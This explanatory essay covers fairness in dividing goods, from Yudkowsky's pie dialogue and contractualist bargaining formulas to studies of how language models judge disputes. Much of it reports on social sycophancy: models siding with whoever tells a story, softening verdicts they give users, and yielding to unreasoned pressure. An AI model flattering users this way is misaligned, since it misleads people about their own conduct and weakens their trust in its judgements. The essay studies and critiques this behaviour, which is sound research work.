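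In *The Bedrock of Fairness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that choosing a procedure raises the original problem again. In his dialogue, three people find a pie in a forest. Yancy wants equal thirds, Zaire wants half because he is hungry, and Xannon looks for a way to settle the disagreement, such as averaging everyone's view of what is fair. If Zaire says he should get half and the others say a third, the average gives him 39 per cent. A reader of the dialogue noticed that Zaire could get 56 per cent by claiming the whole pie. The tenants in the earlier example were biased without meaning to be, but averaging also rewards people who exaggerate on purpose.

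Dividing a pie into equal thirds among three people assumes that differences such as body weight and metabolic rate don't matter, though the division may seem to need no further justification. In a discussion of *Giving N people each 1/Nth is nonetheless a fair sort of thing*, a reader playing devil's advocate asks why the pie shouldn't be divided according to one of those differences instead.

Yudkowsky says he wrote the dialogue for people who respond to the idea of a "Friendly" AI by asking "Friendly to who?" A superintelligent machine can't answer that question for its designers, because they first have to specify what it should compute. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agree.

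This would correct Zaire's factual mistakes, but it might not make him less self-serving. More thinking could help him find better arguments for taking half. In the experiments on the road accident, telling people about their bias didn't help, but having them list the weaknesses of their own case brought the two sides' guesses much closer together. So the result of extrapolation would depend on what kind of thinking the designers chose to extrapolate. Yudkowsky himself raises the related problem that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order.

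Levine and colleagues propose, on contractualist grounds, that an AI system should aim for agreements that the people involved would accept under fair conditions. Actual negotiation is usually too slow, so the system would choose among faster approximations. It might simulate the negotiation in an unfamiliar case and follow a stored rule in a routine one. They see learning from human ratings as one of these approximations, in which the system looks for the judgement in the most similar earlier case. If the raters in those cases favoured one side, the system's judgements will too. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) cites an article by Geoff Keeling and Gabriel, one of Levine's co-authors, that describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims".

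To define the ideal agreement, Levine and colleagues suggest multiplying together what each person gains compared with not cooperating, and choosing the arrangement with the largest product. The system should use a more expensive method only if it expects the improvement in this product to outweigh the extra cost. Suppose that Ana and Ben can earn 12 sweets together and nothing apart. If Ana gets x, the product is

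x(12 − x)

which is largest when each gets 6. But if Ana could earn 6 sweets without Ben, and Ben could earn only 2 without Ana, the product becomes

(x − 6)(10 − x)

and Ana should get 8.

This passes the swap test, because Ben would get 8 if he had the better alternative. It is harder to accept if Ana's alternative is better only because her family owns all the rakes. The formula rewards that kind of advantage, which Rawls's veil would hide. Levine and colleagues allow for other definitions, including one based on what nobody could reasonably reject, and they require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. But designers who use the formula still need a judgement about which advantages may count, preferably from someone who doesn't benefit from them.

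A simulated negotiation also needs a model of what each person wants, and self-interested data is useful for building one. The youngest museum children's choices are a good guide to what each child would ask for in a negotiation, though not to what is fair.

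## How current language models judge fairness

Language models learn first from large amounts of human writing and then from sample answers and human ratings, so they could easily have picked up the human habit of objecting more to getting the smaller share than the larger one. Researchers have found some signs of this, but they have better evidence that models tend to side with whoever is telling them about a dispute.

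### Four pirates and a treasure

*Fair Like Us* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people on the same questions. Each question asked the model or person to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one question, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the pirate, who got a trophy and a jacket worth $73. The pirate had to say whether this share was acceptable. In other versions, the pirate saw what everyone got and could keep the share or swap it for someone else's.

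The pirates value the items differently, so an equal split isn't well defined, and Han and colleagues used standards from the theory of fair division. A *proportional* division gives each of the four at least a quarter of the total by their own valuation, which is $59 for the pirate with the trophy. A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's share. This may be impossible when the items can't be divided, so theorists also use weaker standards, one of which permits envy if removing a single item from the other share would end it. In another question, a pirate whose share is worth $58 to him would envy a share he values at $93, but not if its $40 diamond were removed.

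| | Called the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap | Answers that matched the paired person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% | – |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 28% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% | 55% |

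Models and people ranked the standards in the same order, with envy-free divisions at the top, but most models were stricter. People accepted about half of the divisions that met only a weaker standard, while the models with the most advanced reasoning accepted almost none. No model could have matched people perfectly, because people disagreed with each other. Models agreed with people most when the share was very small or very large, which is also where people agreed most with each other.

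The models may share part of the human asymmetry. When they saw only their own share, the only kind of share that most of them consistently accepted was one worth at least half the treasure to them, or twice a proportional share. This is weak evidence because the other pirates might also be happy with their shares if they wanted different things. Also, a pirate asked whether a share is "acceptable" may consider only whether it is big enough. When Han and colleagues replaced "acceptable" with "fair", the models approved of fewer divisions.

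A better test would use the versions that tell the pirate how much everyone values each other's shares, and compare cases where the pirate envies somebody with cases where somebody envies the pirate. A model that objected only when the pirate was envious would have the human asymmetry.

When a swap would have benefited both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80 per cent of the time. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Phi-4 and the two Gemini models were more likely than people to make swaps that helped only themselves. Han and colleagues think the people who gave something up cared about the other pirate. Some of them may have, but people turned down so many swaps that would have benefited both sides that they may not have read the numbers carefully, so some of the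 generosity could be a mistake.

In these swaps, the model favoured a character it was playing, which is different from favouring itself or AI systems in general. To test for bias towards AI, researchers could describe one party to a dispute as an AI system and the other as a person, then exchange the labels and see whether the division changes.

### The same quarrel from each side

Most people who ask a model about fairness are asking about a dispute of their own. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected such disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, cleared the writer in 42 per cent of the cases where the forum had blamed the writer. The researchers call this "social sycophancy", which means protecting a user's self-image more than the facts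 warrant. One person had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

A model might clear people in this way because it is lenient with everyone. The swap test, which switches the people and changes nothing else, can show whether the verdict depends on who tells the story. Cheng and colleagues later applied a version of this test to posts whose writers the forum had cleared, with each conflict retold from the point of view of the person at fault. Across 11 models, both people were told they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of cases.

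The models could only answer that the teller was or was not in the wrong, so a model that blamed neither person would have to clear both. That model would disagree with the forum but pass the swap test, so the models weren't necessarily partial in 48 per cent of cases.

The facts may also change when a different person tells the story. In one pair of posts, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner, while the mother asks about "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A fair-minded reader who saw only one of these accounts might sympathise with whoever wrote it. Alexis Wang reports in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week project from early 2026, that automated rewriting removed important details from 52 per cent of the retold posts. With all the retold posts included, the rate of siding with both tellers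 was 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 49 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Using only the faithful versions lowered the rate by 13 percentage points, but it was still substantial.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of smaller changes to the story. Superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of four models' verdicts, no more than changed when the models answered the same question again. Telling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent, but not always in the narrator's favour. In one scenario, 24 of 26 changed verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them.

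The bias also depends on how people reach the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 pairs of posts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the companies' consumer apps and their developer interfaces, which most researchers use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cleared both tellers more often in the app, with a difference of 24 percentage points for ChatGPT. DeepSeek cleared both more often through the developer interface, in 82.3 per cent of pairs compared with 43 per cent in the app.

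Klem and Peters say that DeepSeek's app appeared more principled. It may be, but their measure counts only the pairs where the model cleared both tellers. A model that blamed everybody would score zero without being any better at telling who was in the wrong. Counting the pairs where the model blamed both tellers, and those where it blamed only the right one, would settle the question.

Companies can change their apps at any time, so these rates may already be out of date. Short, neutral questions may also give too favourable a picture. *SyPS* (2026) found that sycophancy depends on social cues in the prompt, and real users often sound upset or sure of themselves, or ask for reassurance.

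### A different verdict, or a different answer?

A person with a stake in a dispute may come to believe that their own side is right, or may only say so. Similarly, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can validate a user or soften its criticism without changing its underlying judgement.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an action independently with what they told the user who had done it. Their answers to users were systematically more agreeable or less committed. So a model can, at least sometimes, judge an action less favorably than it tells the user. This looks more like softening a judgment than like the bias of the plaintiffs and defendants who came to see the same accident differently.

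If so, asking differently should help. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in longer conversations and found that having the model take a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8 per cent in debates. That is the best result they report, and debates differ from personal quarrels, such as one over who should have made dinner. Still, someone who wants an honest opinion about such a quarrel could reasonably describe it as being between two strangers.

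### How much of this comes from feedback

The obvious explanation is that models learn from people who like being told they are right. If millions of users rate answers about their own disputes, the model will learn to favour whoever is asking.

Some steps in this explanation have good support. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preference datasets used in training implicitly reward socially sycophantic answers. The same team's *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. After even a brief exchange with a sycophantic model, users were more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. The paper argues that users' approval can then make models more sycophantic still.

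It is less clear that the bias starts with feedback. Hong and colleagues found that alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model behave as its developers want, amplifies sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked at this more closely in three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the models' average scores for social sycophancy at three of these stages.

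| Model | After learning from general text | After learning from sample answers | After learning from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across this and two other benchmarks, that training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

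These results don't fully rule out human feedback as a cause of sycophancy. In all three model families, the answers that raters preferred showed more of the internal signal for sycophancy than the answers they rejected, so preference training does seem to push models toward it, as expected. Many of the sample answers also came from larger models already trained on preferences, so a small model could have picked up the effects of human approval indirectly. Yang and colleagues say they can't trace this. Their averages also leave out the measure of siding with both tellers, so they provide little evidence about the swap test in particular.

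Researchers have shown that preference data reward flattery, but they have only inferred that feedback from interested parties makes models partial in disputes. They could test this by training one copy of a model on the parties' ratings of answers about their disputes, and another copy on outsiders' ratings of the same answers. If the inference is right, the copy trained on the parties' ratings should do worse on the swap test.

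### Pressure, family ties and contradictions

A model can also change its verdict when the person asking is not involved in the dispute. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 per cent of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and gave up 32 per cent of their right answers when pushed away from them. On moral questions, both figures were 37 per cent. They conclude that models respond to moral pressure whether or not it improves the answer.

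But before any pressure, the models' answers matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If a model's first answers are unrelated to those the benchmark counts as right, then "helpful" and "misleading" pressure are no different for that model, and it should change its answers equally often under both. The result may therefore reflect a problem with the moral questions or their labels. It is safer to conclude that models vary a great deal in how easily pressure changes their answers. Under misleading moral pressure, GPT-4o-mini changed 68 per cent of the answers that had matched the benchmark, while GPT-4o changed 13 per cent.

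People often judge a situation differently when someone close to them is affected, and so do models. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one detail, for example by making the hostages "your family". Nearly all the models became more likely to favour breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the family version had the largest effect, at 12 points, whereas most models responded more to a reminder of the good consequences than to the family version.

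This isn't necessarily partiality, because a rule that lets anyone do more for their own family passes the swap test. A model has no family, but if it responds in the same way when a user mentions theirs, it judges the user more favourably than it would a stranger. It then matters whether the model would say the same to the person on the other side.

In *Incoherent by Design* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum asked three language models to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties or a virtue ethicist, and described each situation to them in three ways. They translated the answers into formal logic and checked them for contradictions. The rate of contradiction ranged from negligible to 78 per cent, depending on the situation and the moral theory. The three descriptions of a situation differed slightly in the moral tension they presented, so a consistent reasoner might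 answer some of them differently. The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Verdicts and actions

All of these studies measure what models say. With young children and stickers, that was a poor guide to behaviour.

The pirate study offers weak evidence of a similar gap. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw every share and had to say whether their own was acceptable, they often applied a standard such as proportionality or envy-freeness. When they had to decide whether to swap, and the division wasn't envy-free, 65 to 97 per cent of their reasoning was mainly about their own payoff. But deciding whether to swap differs from judging a share, and the treasure was hypothetical, so the models had nothing to gain or lose from either answer.

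A model that acts for people could also have good reason to depart from an impartial judgement. If Ana asks it to negotiate her pay for raking leaves, it can legitimately push for 8 of the 12 sweets while admitting that 6 would be fair too. If she and Ben ask it to divide the sweets between them, it shouldn't favour her because she typed the request. Researchers could test the second case by having a model divide real money between two people, changing only who gives the instructions, and comparing the payments with what the model had said was fair.
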